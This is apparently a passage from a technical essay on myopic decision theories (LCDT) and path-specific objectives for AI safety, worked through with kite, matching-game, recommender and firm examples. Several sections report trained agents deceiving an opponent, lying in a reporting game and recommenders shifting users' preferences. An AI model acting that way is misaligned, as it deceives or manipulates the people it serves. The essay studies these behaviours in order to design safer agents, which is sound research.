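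Alan Hájek rejects the thesis. In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), he answers arguments for it based on agency, betting and decision theory, and suggests several theoretical roles for the probabilities that Levi considers useless. In a reply to Hájek, Vavova reports that he also thinks the thesis conflicts with mainstream commitments in epistemology.

James Joyce, another opponent of Levi's view, still holds that a deliberating agent is entitled to ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that his disagreement with Levi is mostly about words, because Joyce counts as beliefs some states that Levi's side calls intentions. An LCDT agent does not have the freedom that Joyce describes, because if its forecast affects the choice, it cannot compare its options without the forecast.

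Intending to do something is different from predicting it from evidence. In an example from *Prediction and Decision* (2026), neuroscientists put a chip in your brain that controls your thoughts, and tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You can predict the walk without having decided to take it. A decision also gives you a view of your future, but that view is based on your reasons for acting. An LCDT agent needs its forecast before it decides, so it must rely on evidence or on a calculation like Skyrms's.

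One solution is for something other than the agent to predict the agent's action. Liu and Price imagine an agent who carries a digital assistant that estimates what he is about to do. Together they have probabilities for his current options even if he alone has none. An AI system could have a separate component that forecasts its action and gives the part that chooses only the resulting predictions about other agents. The part that chooses could not infer a probability for its own act from these predictions because it would lack the full model. This might answer the objection to self-prediction, but it would not guarantee calibration. In the matching game, if the component were certain that the agent would choose heads, the agent would choose tails.

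## True beliefs with an objective that leaves out some effects

An LCDT agent can be wrong about the acts it rejects even if its forecast is calibrated. Designers could instead leave the agent's predictions alone and change what it maximises. The agent would use the full model to predict everything its action would cause, but count only the part of the effect that comes through permitted causal paths. Calling this an objective may or may not answer the objection that the agent has false beliefs, but the calculation can also differ from LCDT's enough to change what the agent does.

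### Path-specific effects

The method comes from statistics, where researchers often want to know how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001, Pearl (2013) imagines a drug that gives some patients headaches. They take aspirin, which may change how well the drug works. The question is whether the drug would still be effective if the manufacturer removed this side effect. Giving everyone the same dose of aspirin would not answer it, because even without the side effect, patients would take different amounts for other reasons. We need to know how each patient would respond to the drug while taking the amount of aspirin they would have taken without the drug.

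Pearl calls the resulting comparison the natural direct effect. Write M(a) for the value of the intermediate variable under act a, and Y(a, m) for the outcome when the act is a and the intermediate variable is m. The natural direct effect of a, compared with a reference act a*, is

E[Y(a, M(a*))] − E[Y(a*)]

The term Y(a, M(a*)) is a nested counterfactual. It is the outcome of doing a when M has the value it would have had under a*.

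For the delivery robot, let a be ringing, a* staying silent, and M the resident's decision about the door. Ringing has an expected utility of 8 and silence 2, so the total effect of ringing is 6. If the door opens only when it would have opened without the bell, ringing has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1. The natural direct effect is therefore 1 − 2 = −1, which is just the utility lost by the act of ringing.

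Pearl extends this to any set of paths:

1. Choose a reference act and mark the arrows that may carry the effect.
2. For each variable, separate the direct causes whose arrows are marked from the others.
3. Hold the others at the values they would have had under the reference act, in the same background circumstances.
4. Calculate the effect of changing the act in this altered model.

The background circumstances are everything the graph leaves to chance, such as the weather. Step 3 keeps them the same in the actual and hypothetical situations, which LCDT does not do.

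### The path-specific objective

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turned this measure into an objective for an agent to maximise. They divide the state of the environment into a robust part and a delicate part. A state is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and if deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. The political views of a recommender system's users are an example. Few designers would want to specify which views the system should encourage, or to let it learn which views lead to the most clicks. In other cases, the law may forbid rewarding an agent for its influence, as with deliberately moving the price of an asset, or the agent may be able to tamper with whatever delivers the reward.

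The objective requires a default action a* and a policy π for later steps, which is the policy the agent currently expects to follow. From the present step onwards, the designers delete the arrows into the delicate state from the agent's actions and from the robust state. Part of the paper's Proposition 1 is that the objective for an action a then equals, apart from a constant,

U(a, π, Z(a*))

This is the utility of taking a and then following π, with the delicate state Z held at the values it would have had after the default action. The constant is the utility of the default action. It is the same for every a, so it doesn't affect the choice.

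Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with a small experiment in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into the river without losing any reward. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. The researchers treated the person's position as delicate and held it at its present value when scoring the agent's plans. Under this scoring, pushing the person doesn't clear the short path, so the agent went the long way and earned 1. In another version, the agent acted at random 10% of the time and so sometimes pushed the person by accident. It then saw that the short path was clear and took it, which raised its average reward to 1.43.

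If we classify other agents' decisions as delicate, the objective resembles LCDT, with the default action in place of the own-action forecast. But designers choose the default, and it need not be a prediction. Farquhar and colleagues require that it not depend on the policy the agent is learning, because otherwise the standard proofs that training converges would not apply. This rules out using a calibrated forecast as the default, since such a forecast depends on that policy by definition.

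The two proposals also treat the agent's later self differently. The path-specific objective holds the later policy fixed, but that policy can still respond to what the agent finds. In the earlier paperclip factory example, the path-specific agent therefore builds whatever it forecasts, as a CDT agent would, unless the designers classified its later decisions as delicate.

### Instrumental control incentives

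Proposition 1 also concerns the agent's incentives. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable X if influencing X is useful to it as a means. *Agent Incentives* (2021) defines this with a nested counterfactual. Suppose the agent follows an optimal policy, but X takes the value it would have had under some other action. If this changes the agent's expected utility, whichever optimal policy it follows, the agent has an instrumental control incentive over X. The delivery robot has one over the door, because ringing is normally worth 8 but is worth only 1 if the door behaves as it would have if the robot had stayed silent.

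An agent can have such an incentive over X exactly when the graph has a directed path from its decision through X to its utility. The path-specific objective deletes every path from the action to the delicate state. An agent that maximises this objective behaves like an ordinary maximiser in the altered graph, so Farquhar and colleagues read its incentives from that graph. The agent can therefore have no such incentive over the delicate state.

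*Agent Incentives* had already applied the idea to a recommender system. A system rewarded for actual clicks has an incentive to change users' opinions. The redesigned system is rewarded for the clicks predicted by a model of users' original opinions, so it still gains by recommending articles they would like but not by changing what they like.

A counterfactual oracle earns a score only for answers that nobody reads. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes how a coin toss decides whether people read the oracle's answer or score it. The oracle therefore can't influence people when it has an incentive to, whereas an agent with a path-specific objective can always influence them but has no incentive to.

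*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes incentives of this kind from intentions. Instrumental control incentives concern whether optimal policies would gain or lose from control over a variable, while intentions concern the reasons for which an agent chose its policy. On that paper's definition, however, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through the outcome to its utility. Deleting the path therefore rules out the intention as well as the incentive, as long as the agent actually optimises in the altered graph.

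### Two ways to fill in the owner's decision

LCDT replaces the kite owner's decision with a random draw that has no connection to anything else in the model. A nested counterfactual keeps some of the connections. To compare them, suppose a storm destroys the kite with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. The agent still forecasts a 10% chance of burning the kite, and the owner still flies an intact kite with probability 0.8, so the owner flies it with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576.

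In the nested version, we draw an action from the forecast and ask what state the kite would have been in after that action, with the same storm or lack of one. The owner responds to that hypothetical kite. Both versions give flying a probability of 0.576 for either act, but they combine it differently with the fate of the real kite:

| Act | Kite | Owner | Full model | Independent draw | Nested |
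|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greets | Survives | Flies it | 0.64 | 0.461 | 0.576 |
| Greets | Survives | Does not fly it | 0.16 | 0.339 | 0.224 |
| Greets | Destroyed | Flies it | 0 | 0.115 | 0 |
| Greets | Destroyed | Does not fly it | 0.2 | 0.085 | 0.2 |
| Burns | Destroyed | Flies it | 0 | 0.576 | 0.576 |
| Burns | Destroyed | Does not fly it | 1 | 0.424 | 0.424 |

After a greeting, the independent draw assigns probability 0.2 × 0.576 = 0.115 to the owner flying a kite that the storm has destroyed. The nested version assigns this probability 0, because a storm that destroys the real kite also destroys the hypothetical one. After the agent burns the kite, both versions assign probability 0.576 to the owner flying a destroyed kite. So the nested version removes the impossible combinations caused by the weather, but not those caused by the agent's own act.

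This can change the agent's choice. Suppose the noise of an intact kite in flight has a utility of −10, as before, but burning the kite now has a utility of −5. The expected utility of greeting the owner is −4.6 with the independent draw, −5.8 in the nested version, and −6.4 in the full model. An agent using the independent draw therefore greets the owner, while an agent using either of the other two burns the kite.

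If the agent correctly forecasts one definite act a*, the nested version agrees with the full model about everything that follows from a*. When the agent does a*, every variable we hold at its value under a* already has that value, so holding it there changes nothing. Pearl calls this principle the law of composition. For example, an agent that is certain to greet assigns probability 0.64 to the owner flying an intact kite and 0 to the owner flying a destroyed one, as in the full model. With the same forecast, the independent draw still assigns 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.128 to the owner flying a destroyed kite, which is impossible. Calibration makes LCDT right about each agent's decision taken separately, but not necessarily about combinations of events, which the nested version also gets right.

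A compromise is to draw the owner's decision separately for each kind of weather. The probability of flying is then 0 in a storm and 0.72 otherwise, and all the results match the nested column. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) treats natural direct effects in roughly this way, drawing the intermediate variable from its distribution under the reference act within groups defined by other variables. This method works for the kite only if the model includes the storm.

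Farquhar and colleagues define their objective with the nested version, but their practical methods are closer to the independent draw. They suggest sampling the delicate state from a prediction of how it would develop under a trusted policy, sampling it from a simple rule, or leaving it as it is now.

### What experiments cannot identify

A quantity is identifiable if the available data and the assumptions of the causal model are enough to determine it. Nested counterfactuals are often not identifiable, because they combine what happens after one act with what would have happened after another, and nobody can observe both in the same case.

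Suppose the agent stores the kite over the winter in either a damp shed or a hot attic. Half of all kites survive in each place, and in spring the owner flies a surviving kite with probability 0.8. The agent is considering the shed, and its default action is the attic. Experiments can establish each of these probabilities, but the nested quantity also depends on whether the same kites would survive in both places. Perhaps half of all kites are sturdy enough to survive anywhere. Or perhaps half are paper kites, which survive only in the attic, and half are plastic ones, which survive only in the shed. If we do not record what the kites are made of, an experiment gives the same results in either case:

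| Assumption | Owner flies a ruined kite | Owner flies an intact kite |
|---|---|---|
| Sturdy kites survive in both places | 0 | 0.4 |
| Each kite survives in only one place | 0.4 | 0 |
| Independent draw | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The independent draw needs only the probabilities that experiments provide, so LCDT can learn everything its cut model requires. An agent with the nested objective, however, has to assume something about kites that it could never test by moving them around. This difficulty does not arise in the storm example, because burning destroys every kite and so only one joint distribution of the two outcomes is possible.

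Pearl gave an example of a path-specific effect that is not identifiable even in a fully specified graph with no hidden common causes, and left open the general question of when such effects are identifiable. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) presents the answer that Avin, Shpitser and Pearl found in 2005. In a graph without hidden variables, the effect along a chosen set of paths is identifiable if and only if the graph contains no recanting witness. A recanting witness is a variable that the act affects directly and that has both a permitted path and a blocked path to the outcome. In the noisy version of the kite story, the kite is a recanting witness because it affects the noise both directly, which the objective counts, and through the owner, which the objective ignores. The calculation therefore requires the kite to be in two states at once.

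Recanting witnesses are common. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) considers a treatment that can affect an outcome directly, through either of two intermediate variables, or through the first and then the second. The effects along the two paths that begin at the first intermediate variable are generally not identifiable. In the path-specific objective, the robust state at the next step is usually a recanting witness, because it affects later rewards both directly and through the delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues accept that experiments can identify their objective only for effects within a single step. They expect designers to calculate it in simulation, where a computer can replay the same random events after a different action, so the result depends on the simulator's accuracy.

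Even without a recanting witness, the theorem assumes that the outcome in the counterfactual world where one act is taken is independent of the intermediate variable in the world where another is taken. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, show how this assumption can fail undetected, using a hypothetical study of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness. Some people join a randomised trial, where a clinic treats a side effect of the drug. Others have no clinic and decide for themselves whether to take the drug. The researchers want to know how people would fare with access to the clinic if they took the drug only when they would have taken it outside the trial. People who readily accept treatment are more likely to take the drug outside the trial and more likely to use the clinic inside it. If nobody records this tendency, the usual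 formula gives a wrong answer, and an experiment that randomly assigned both trial membership and the drug would not reveal the problem.

*Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) uses proxies for unmeasured causes to identify an effect that bypasses the recanting witness. *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (2021) changes the definition so that the effect is identifiable even when there is a recanting witness. Neither helps an agent that wants the original nested quantity along a path through the witness, as with the noisy kite.

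### Splitting the action into parts

Robins and Richardson proposed a way to avoid comparing different worlds, and Robins and colleagues develop it further. They start from a trial of giving up smoking, where the outcome is a heart attack and the intermediate variable is high blood pressure. The nested counterfactual is a smoker's risk of a heart attack if they had the blood pressure of a non-smoker. Suppose nicotine affects the heart only by raising blood pressure, and the other toxins in cigarettes have no effect on blood pressure. The nested counterfactual is then the risk of a heart attack from smoking nicotine-free cigarettes.

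We can now replace the single act of smoking with two acts, taking in nicotine and taking in everything else. In the existing trial, each person does both or neither. The effects of the two acts are called separable if this trial is enough to predict what would happen if people did one without the other. Robins and colleagues prove that, in a graph without hidden variables, this is possible exactly when no variable is a direct effect of both acts. This condition corresponds to the absence of a recanting witness. But here people can actually do one act without the other, so a later trial could test the prediction by giving people nicotine-free cigarettes.

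In the example of the two competing firms, we can split the first firm's action. Its output affects the price directly, and it affects the rival through what the rival sees. The firm could produce one quantity and report another. If it reports 4 and secretly produces 6, the rival produces 4, the price is 2 and the firm earns 12. The calibrated LCDT firm expected to earn exactly this from an output of 6, so its prediction is correct if it produces 6 in secret, though wrong if it does so openly. Pearl suggested using natural direct effects in a similar case, to decide whether a firm should conceal a decision from a competitor.

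Burning a kite can't be divided in this way. One part of the act would have to destroy the kite that makes the noise, and the other would have to determine the state of the kite that the owner flies, but these are the same kite. The agent could burn it secretly, so that the owner still planned to fly it, but the owner couldn't carry out the plan. If the owner's decision node represented only the plan, the split would be possible, and the agent's calculation would describe what happens when it burns the kite secretly.

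Medical researchers have the same difficulty with real treatments. *Causal mediation analysis for a time-to-event endpoint* (2026) suggests dividing chemotherapy into a component that causes toxicity and a component that kills cancer cells, so that a future drug might include only the second. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) considers how much of the benefit of knee surgery comes from faster walking. The quality of the artificial knee and the skill of the surgeon are clearly separate components, but both probably affect walking speed, so neither isolates that path. A designer giving an AI system a path-specific objective would have to ask whether each of its actions has components that isolate the relevant path.

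### Side effects and the recommender experiment

An agent with no incentive to influence people may still influence them by accident. Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate state stable if actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens easily under pressure in the right places but stays shut if someone uses it as a mallet. Their method makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is stable, and they know of no general way to prove stability.

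Their main experiment used a simulated recommender system from earlier work by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike. The simulation had 10 types of user and 10 types of article, and ran for 2,000 steps in each of 20 environments. At each step the system made 10 recommendations and received a reward of 1 for each click. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and all users became slightly more interested in whatever type of article they had seen. Every 10 steps, copies of the most successful neural networks replaced the least successful. This selection favoured systems that attracted predictable users and made their tastes more predictable still.

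The experimenters treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust. To select networks, they scored each one as if preferences had developed without the system's influence. One version of the scoring froze preferences at their starting values. Another simulated how preferences would have changed under random recommendations. A third assumed that each user's favourite topic became a little more popular at every step.

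Across 100 runs, all three versions reduced the drift in preferences compared with the ordinary system, and the version using simulated random recommendations reduced it slightly more than the others. The paper plots the reduction but gives no summary number. Accuracy did not drop noticeably, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

But preferences still drifted under every version, and to some extent even when the recommendations were random. The simulated users become more interested in anything they see, so a system that correctly predicts their tastes will strengthen those tastes even with no incentive to do so. The simulation itself made the state that the designers wanted to protect unstable. The experiment supports the claim about incentives, but it also shows that removing an incentive may not be enough to prevent the effect. In a worse case,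 the articles a user finds most interesting might also be the ones most likely to radicalise them. A system with no incentive to radicalise anyone would still recommend those articles.

LCDT has the same limit, which was one of Collman's objections. The path-specific agent may predict exactly how upset the kite's owner will be, but it gives this no weight if the owner's reaction lies on a blocked path. Designers also have to decide which variables to include and which are delicate, and Farquhar and colleagues describe deciding which are delicate as a complicated ethical decision.

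### Tests on deception

In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) tried the path-specific objective in two small games. They count an agent as deceiving another about a claim if the claim is false, the other agent believes it, the deceiver does not, and the deceiver intentionally causes the other's decision.

In one game, an agent is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It chooses to defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees this choice decides whether to attack. The opponent wants to attack only a weak agent. The agent gets 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for doing what suits its type, which is to defend if strong and retreat if weak. Because weak agents are rare, the opponent does best to attack only those that retreat. An honest agent, which always does what suits its type, then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1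 = 2.8, while an agent that always defends has 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9. Ordinary training produced this deceptive policy. When the experimenters removed the arrow from the agent's choice to the opponent's, the agent could affect only the utility it got for suiting its type, and it learned to be honest.

In the other game, the agent could gain only through another player's decision. The agent knew a number from 0 to 2 and could report it to the other player, who had to bet on it. The agent usually did best if the bet was correct, but one time in ten it did better if the other player bet on the next number. Ordinary training led it to lie on those occasions. With the path-specific objective it learned nothing, because every report had the same value. LCDT is indifferent in Approval-Direction with a human for the same reason.

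Sahbane and colleagues did better in this game with a method called shielding, which starts from a policy known to be honest and accepts an improved policy only after checking that the new policy does not deceive. The shielded agent learned to report the number truthfully every time. The check covered every possible situation, but the game had only one step and the opponent's policy never changed. The experimenters say that the check may become intractable in larger problems. Shielding also needs a precise definition of deception, which Shimi and Hubinger had hoped to avoid.

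## Choosing by a model the agent knows to be false

An LCDT agent that expects to burn the kite with 10% probability makes two predictions about whether the owner will fly the kite if it burns. Its full model gives a probability of 0, and its cut model gives 0.72. The agent learns with the full model and chooses with the cut model, so it fails the agreement test.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in the discussion of *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*. He argued that an agent able to build a causal model could use the same reasoning to see that each arrow LCDT has deleted belongs there. Byrnes thinks of causality as part of an agent's world model rather than a separate diagram on top of it. If he is right, deleting an arrow always contradicts something the agent knows.

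Hubinger replied that the agent should know about these causal chains but not care about them. A critic who claims that the agent would abandon LCDT would have to find a case where LCDT itself recommends the change, and an LCDT agent assumes that self-modification achieves nothing. Shimi answered that the agent consults its world model once, to draw a causal graph of the task, then deletes arrows and chooses using only the remaining graph.

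Shimi shows that neither model has to contain both the 0 and the 0.72. But the agent has both models, so its beliefs are still inconsistent. Hubinger accepts the inconsistency but denies that it would lead the agent to change its decision theory. Neither of them disputes Byrnes's main claim, that the agent could tell where the arrows belong.

Shimi's separation also has to be complete. Another commenter imagined an agent that is sure it cannot influence people, but whose records show that when similar agents took a certain action, people responded the same way 90% of the time. The agent might then count on that response. One of the proposers answered that this would happen only if LCDT were implemented imperfectly, because a true LCDT agent learns the pattern but ignores it when choosing.

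### A ticket on the kite

The price an agent will pay for a bet shows which probability it is acting on, so bets can reveal whether its beliefs agree. Suppose burning the kite has a utility of 1 and greeting the owner has a utility of 0. A machine sells tickets for 0.50 that pay 1 if the owner flies the kite. The agent decides at the same time whether to burn the kite and whether to buy a ticket. (If a person sold the tickets, LCDT would delete the arrow from the agent's payment to the seller's decision to hand one over.)

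| Choice | Full model | Cut model |
|---|---|---|
| Burn, buy a ticket | 0.50 | 1.22 |
| Burn, no ticket | 1 | 1 |
| Greet, buy a ticket | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Greet, no ticket | 0 | 0 |

The agent burns the kite and buys a ticket, expecting 1 + 0.72 − 0.50 = 1.22. The owner can't fly a burnt kite, so the agent is certain to get 0.50, as its full model predicted. It could have had 1 by not buying the ticket.

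*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) discusses a puzzle about a sleeper who does not know how often she has been woken. It similarly suggests that CDT fails because its decisions are influenced by the values of outcomes the agent knows to be impossible. In the kite example, the ticket seems worth buying only because the cut model predicts that the owner will fly a burnt kite.

A calibrated forecast prevents the loss. Burning adds 1 to the agent's utility with or without a ticket, so the agent always burns. If it forecasts this correctly, the owner has no chance of flying the kite in its cut model, and the agent doesn't buy a ticket. Any forecast probability of burning above 3/8 is enough to stop it from buying one.

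A calibrated agent can still miss a good bet. If the ticket paid 10, greeting the owner and buying one would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.50 = 7.50. But the LCDT agent would always burn the kite, so a calibrated forecast would make the ticket look worthless, and the agent would get only 1.

### A game the agent always loses

In the matching game, the other player sees whether the agent chose heads or tails and always chooses the opposite. Even a calibrated forecast leads to losses in this game. Suppose playing costs 0.40 and a match pays 1, but the agent can decline to play, in which case the other player tosses a coin.

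With a forecast of 50% heads and 50% tails, the cut model gives an even chance of a match, so the agent expects to gain 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10 by playing. It plays and loses 0.40. If it chooses by tossing a fair coin, its forecast is calibrated, but it still loses every round. After 100 rounds, it has lost 40 instead of gaining the 10 it expected. It can record every loss in its full model and still play the next round, because LCDT chooses with the cut model.

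No other forecast would make the agent stop. The other player always ends up with heads or tails, so in the cut model the two probabilities add up to 1 and at least one is ½ or more. The agent therefore always expects at least 0.10 from one of its choices.

This depends on what the other player does when the agent declines. If the other player went home instead of tossing a coin, an agent certain of declining would expect no match, so it would decline. Its forecast would be calibrated and would not lower its payoff. But an agent that began with the 50/50 forecast would still play.

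### The Adversarial Offer

CDT avoids both of these losses because it uses the full model, but it can lose money to someone who predicts its choices. In the Adversarial Offer, an example from *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021), a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, so a box the buyer chooses contains $3 with probability 0.25, and a buyer who buys one loses $0.25 on average.

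A CDT buyer cannot change yesterday's prediction, so it values each box by the probabilities it held before choosing. At least one box must contain money, so the buyer assigns at least one box a probability of ½ or more of containing $3. It therefore expects at least $1.50 from that box and pays $1 for it.

The same arithmetic leads an LCDT agent to play the matching game. However, the Adversarial Offer assumes that the seller can predict the buyer and that the buyer cannot randomise unpredictably. The matching game needs neither assumption, because the other player sees the agent's choice before responding.

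This weakens one defence of CDT. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues that in any realistic version of a similarly unstable problem, reasoning with CDT would amount to choosing at random. It suggests that the Adversarial Offer may be unrealisable for the same reason. Oesterheld and Conitzer say that the seller only needs to predict slightly better than chance. If she is right 55% of the time, she can profit from a CDT buyer by putting any amount between $2 and about $2.22 in the box she expects the buyer to leave. An LCDT agent can be completely unpredictable and still lose the matching game, because the other player sees how its coin lands.

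Another defence of CDT, based on risk aversion, applies at least partly to LCDT. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, shows that in some unstable cases CDT recommends the risky option only if the agent is risk-neutral. A risk-averse LCDT agent could refuse an apparently even chance of gaining 0.60 or losing 0.40. But if the fee were 0.01 instead of 0.40, the agent would have to be extremely risk-averse to refuse, because it would see an even chance of gaining 0.99 or losing 0.01.

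In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) points out that for almost any two decision theories, there is a case where one does better on average than the other. He gives a case where evidential decision theory predictably does worse than CDT. A single bad result therefore doesn't refute LCDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer anticipate this kind of reply by distinguishing between earning less than a rival and losing money when one could walk away, as the LCDT agent in the matching game could.

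A supporter of CDT could also dismiss the Adversarial Offer as irrelevant. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this defence to saying that nobody should judge a car by how it performs underwater. The defence is more convincing for LCDT, because its proposers recommend it mainly for imitation, where its two models agree. Outside imitation, though, the conditions for a loss are ordinary ones, in which a person sees what a system has done and responds.

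Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that CDT could avoid the loss by considering several probability distributions and judging each option by the worst one. An LCDT agent could similarly judge each act by its worst forecast. It would judge heads by the forecast that it is certain to choose heads, so it would expect no match and decline to play. But this resembles Nash LCDT, a variant Shimi and Hubinger rejected as too pessimistic.

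Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study another repair, in which an agent facing Newcomb's Problem considers that it might be a simulation run by the predictor. If it assigns this a probability of one half, CDT values taking one box at $499,500 more than taking both, because taking one box in the simulation causes the predictor to fill the opaque box. If the predictor were tagged as an agent, LCDT would delete that influence, and the agent would still take both boxes.

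### Sure losses and Dutch books

In an extended version of the Adversarial Offer, the buyer can pay $0.20 on Monday to avoid the offer on Tuesday. On Monday, a CDT buyer treats his later choice like any other uncertain event. He expects to buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays the $0.20, although he could refuse both offers and lose nothing. In another variant, the buyer's wife, who uses the same decision theory and shares his bank account, makes the Monday decision, and she also pays.

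The wife's version also applies to LCDT. Suppose two LCDT systems share an account, and the first is about to play the matching game. The second can pay a machine 0.20 to cancel the fee and the prize without either player knowing. No path leads from this payment to anyone's decision, so LCDT deletes nothing. The second system correctly expects the first to lose 0.40, so it pays the machine. The account loses 0.20, but it would have lost nothing if both systems had declined.

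A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, argued in *Dutch-Booking CDT* that a bookmaker could make one against a CDT agent whose causal expectations differ from its conditional ones. In a later version of the argument, the bookmaker sells the agent a bet before the agent acts and buys it back for less as the agent chooses its action.

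Suppose the bookmaker sells the LCDT agent a certificate for 0.04. If the agent burns the kite, the certificate pays 0.72, minus 1 if the owner flies the kite. If the agent greets the owner, the certificate is void. The agent gives burning a probability of 0.1, so under the full model the certificate is worth 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.072, and the agent buys it. When the agent chooses its act, it uses the cut model, in which the certificate is worth 0.72 − 0.72 = 0 even if it burns the kite. Whichever act it chooses, it therefore sells the certificate back for 0.02 and loses 0.02 overall.

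This argument depends on three assumptions:

- The agent gives burning a positive probability. Demski notes that the possible loss shrinks as this probability falls. If the agent knows what it will do, the argument applies only to that act. A calibrated forecast of a definite act would therefore protect the LCDT agent here, because its two models agree about the owner's decision after that act.
- The agent does not expect to sell the certificate back. If it did, it would not pay 0.04 for something it would resell for 0.02.
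- The agent uses the full model's prediction of the owner when it buys the certificate. But buying is also a decision, and it might influence the agent's later act, which affects the owner through the kite. On the literal reading of LCDT's rule, the agent already deletes the arrow from the kite to the owner at this stage. It values the certificate at 0 and does not buy it. On the narrower reading, it deletes only the arrow to its own later decision, so the Dutch book works.

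Demski argues only that agents' causal and conditional expectations should agree, not that agents should give up CDT. A CDT agent in the kite example meets this requirement because no arrow enters its decision node. LCDT makes the two expectations disagree by deleting an arrow elsewhere in the graph.

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) criticises CDT because its agents imagine that too many correlations would break. A CDT agent facing a perfect predictor imagines that the predictor could be wrong about its present choice. An LCDT agent goes further and imagines that someone watching it will respond as if they had not seen what it did.

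### Reading the cut as an objective

In 2021, a research trainee supervised by Hubinger argued that the cut is better understood as an objective than as a belief. Teaching it as a belief would be like telling an AI system that 2 + 2 = 5, and a capable agent would discard it. If it is an objective, the agent wants a high reward but does not want to get it through other agents, much as people may want to do the right thing but refuse to kill babies to achieve it.

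The agent's response to evidence supports the view that its choices do not depend on a belief about its influence on the other player. A gambler who overestimates a horse should change his mind after watching it lose 100 races. The LCDT agent can lose the matching game 100 times, correctly predict that it will lose again, and still play, because its choices do not respond to evidence about its influence.

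On this reading, the agent could pass the agreement test. It would predict that it would lose 0.40, but score the act as if the other player had responded to the forecast. A critic could no longer call it inconsistent, because it would be maximising its own objective. But each act would get the same score as before, so the agent would make the same choices and still buy the ticket, paying to play a game it knew it could not win.

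The comparison with moral scruples is also incomplete, because an aversion to influencing people would not explain why the LCDT agent counts a prize it knows it won't receive. Like a shopkeeper who loses some sales because he refuses to pressure customers, the agent gives up the benefits of influencing others, as intended. But the shopkeeper doesn't count the money from sales he knows he won't make.

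Path-specific objectives, which count only the effects along permitted causal paths, have the same problem. If the owner's decision is on a blocked path and the default action is greeting, the agent scores burning with a ticket at 1 + 0.8 − 0.50 = 1.30, but actually gets 0.50. In the matching game, if the default is to decline, the agent scores playing at 0.10, but actually loses 0.40. To avoid these losses, the agent would have to account for how the other person would really respond, which the designers wanted it to ignore.

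### Whether the cut would last

Hubinger's reply to Byrnes is correct about the agent's own motives. Suppose the agent has 100 rounds of the matching game ahead of it and can switch to CDT now. The full model predicts that switching would save 40. But LCDT ignores the agent's influence on its later decisions, so switching appears to gain it nothing, and the agent wouldn't give up even 0.01 to switch.

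But the agent sees no benefit in keeping LCDT either, so it would switch to save even a little electricity, as in Imitation with self-modification.

LCDT also makes deliberate learning seem pointless to an agent. Suppose a prize of 1 is in one of two boxes, and the agent can pay 0.10 to find out which before choosing. A CDT agent pays, because looking raises its expected utility from 0.50 to 0.90. An LCDT agent thinks its later choice has the same chance of being right whether or not it looks, so it doesn't pay.

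The training-programme participant made a related point by distinguishing the LCDT rule from the system that uses it. The rule needs a finished causal graph, which some other part of the system or its training must produce. If LCDT governed the choice of what to learn, the agent would have no reason to improve its model. If something else governs that choice, LCDT's safety properties don't automatically extend to it.

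Training could also remove the cut without the agent choosing this. A training process that scores the system on its actual winnings will favour declining the matching game, because declining earns 0 and playing loses 0.40. The participant regarded how to keep the system using LCDT throughout training as an open problem. One suggestion was to allow only systems that developers can verify are using LCDT.

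Developers might have to check the agent's causal graph as well as its decision rule, because errors in the graph could compensate for the cut. For example, training could produce a false arrow from playing the game to losing it that bypasses the other player's decision. LCDT would leave that arrow in place, so the agent would decline to play while still following LCDT. In Iterated Imitation, a false arrow from the early misses to the final reward could restore the incentive to miss on purpose.

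### Theorems on what capable agents must know

Several recent theorems show that an agent that performs well enough across many situations must have learned a model of its environment. Their conclusions are about what we can recover from an agent's behaviour, so they don't clearly support Byrnes.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study how well an agent that makes a single decision adapts to interventions on the variables in its environment. The agent's regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible policy's. If the agent has no regret under any mixture of these interventions, its choices almost always determine the causal graph and probabilities of all the variables that affect its utility. If its regret is small, its choices determine an approximate model, whose errors grow in proportion to the regret.

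The proof works by finding the point at which changing the environment changes the best action. In the Imitation problem, suppose we know only that the human prefers *b*. With probability m, we force the human to choose *a*. Otherwise, the human chooses freely, picking *b* with unknown probability q. The best choice changes from *b* to *a* when (1 − m)q falls below ½. If an optimal agent switches at m = 1/3, we can infer from its behavior alone that q is ¾.

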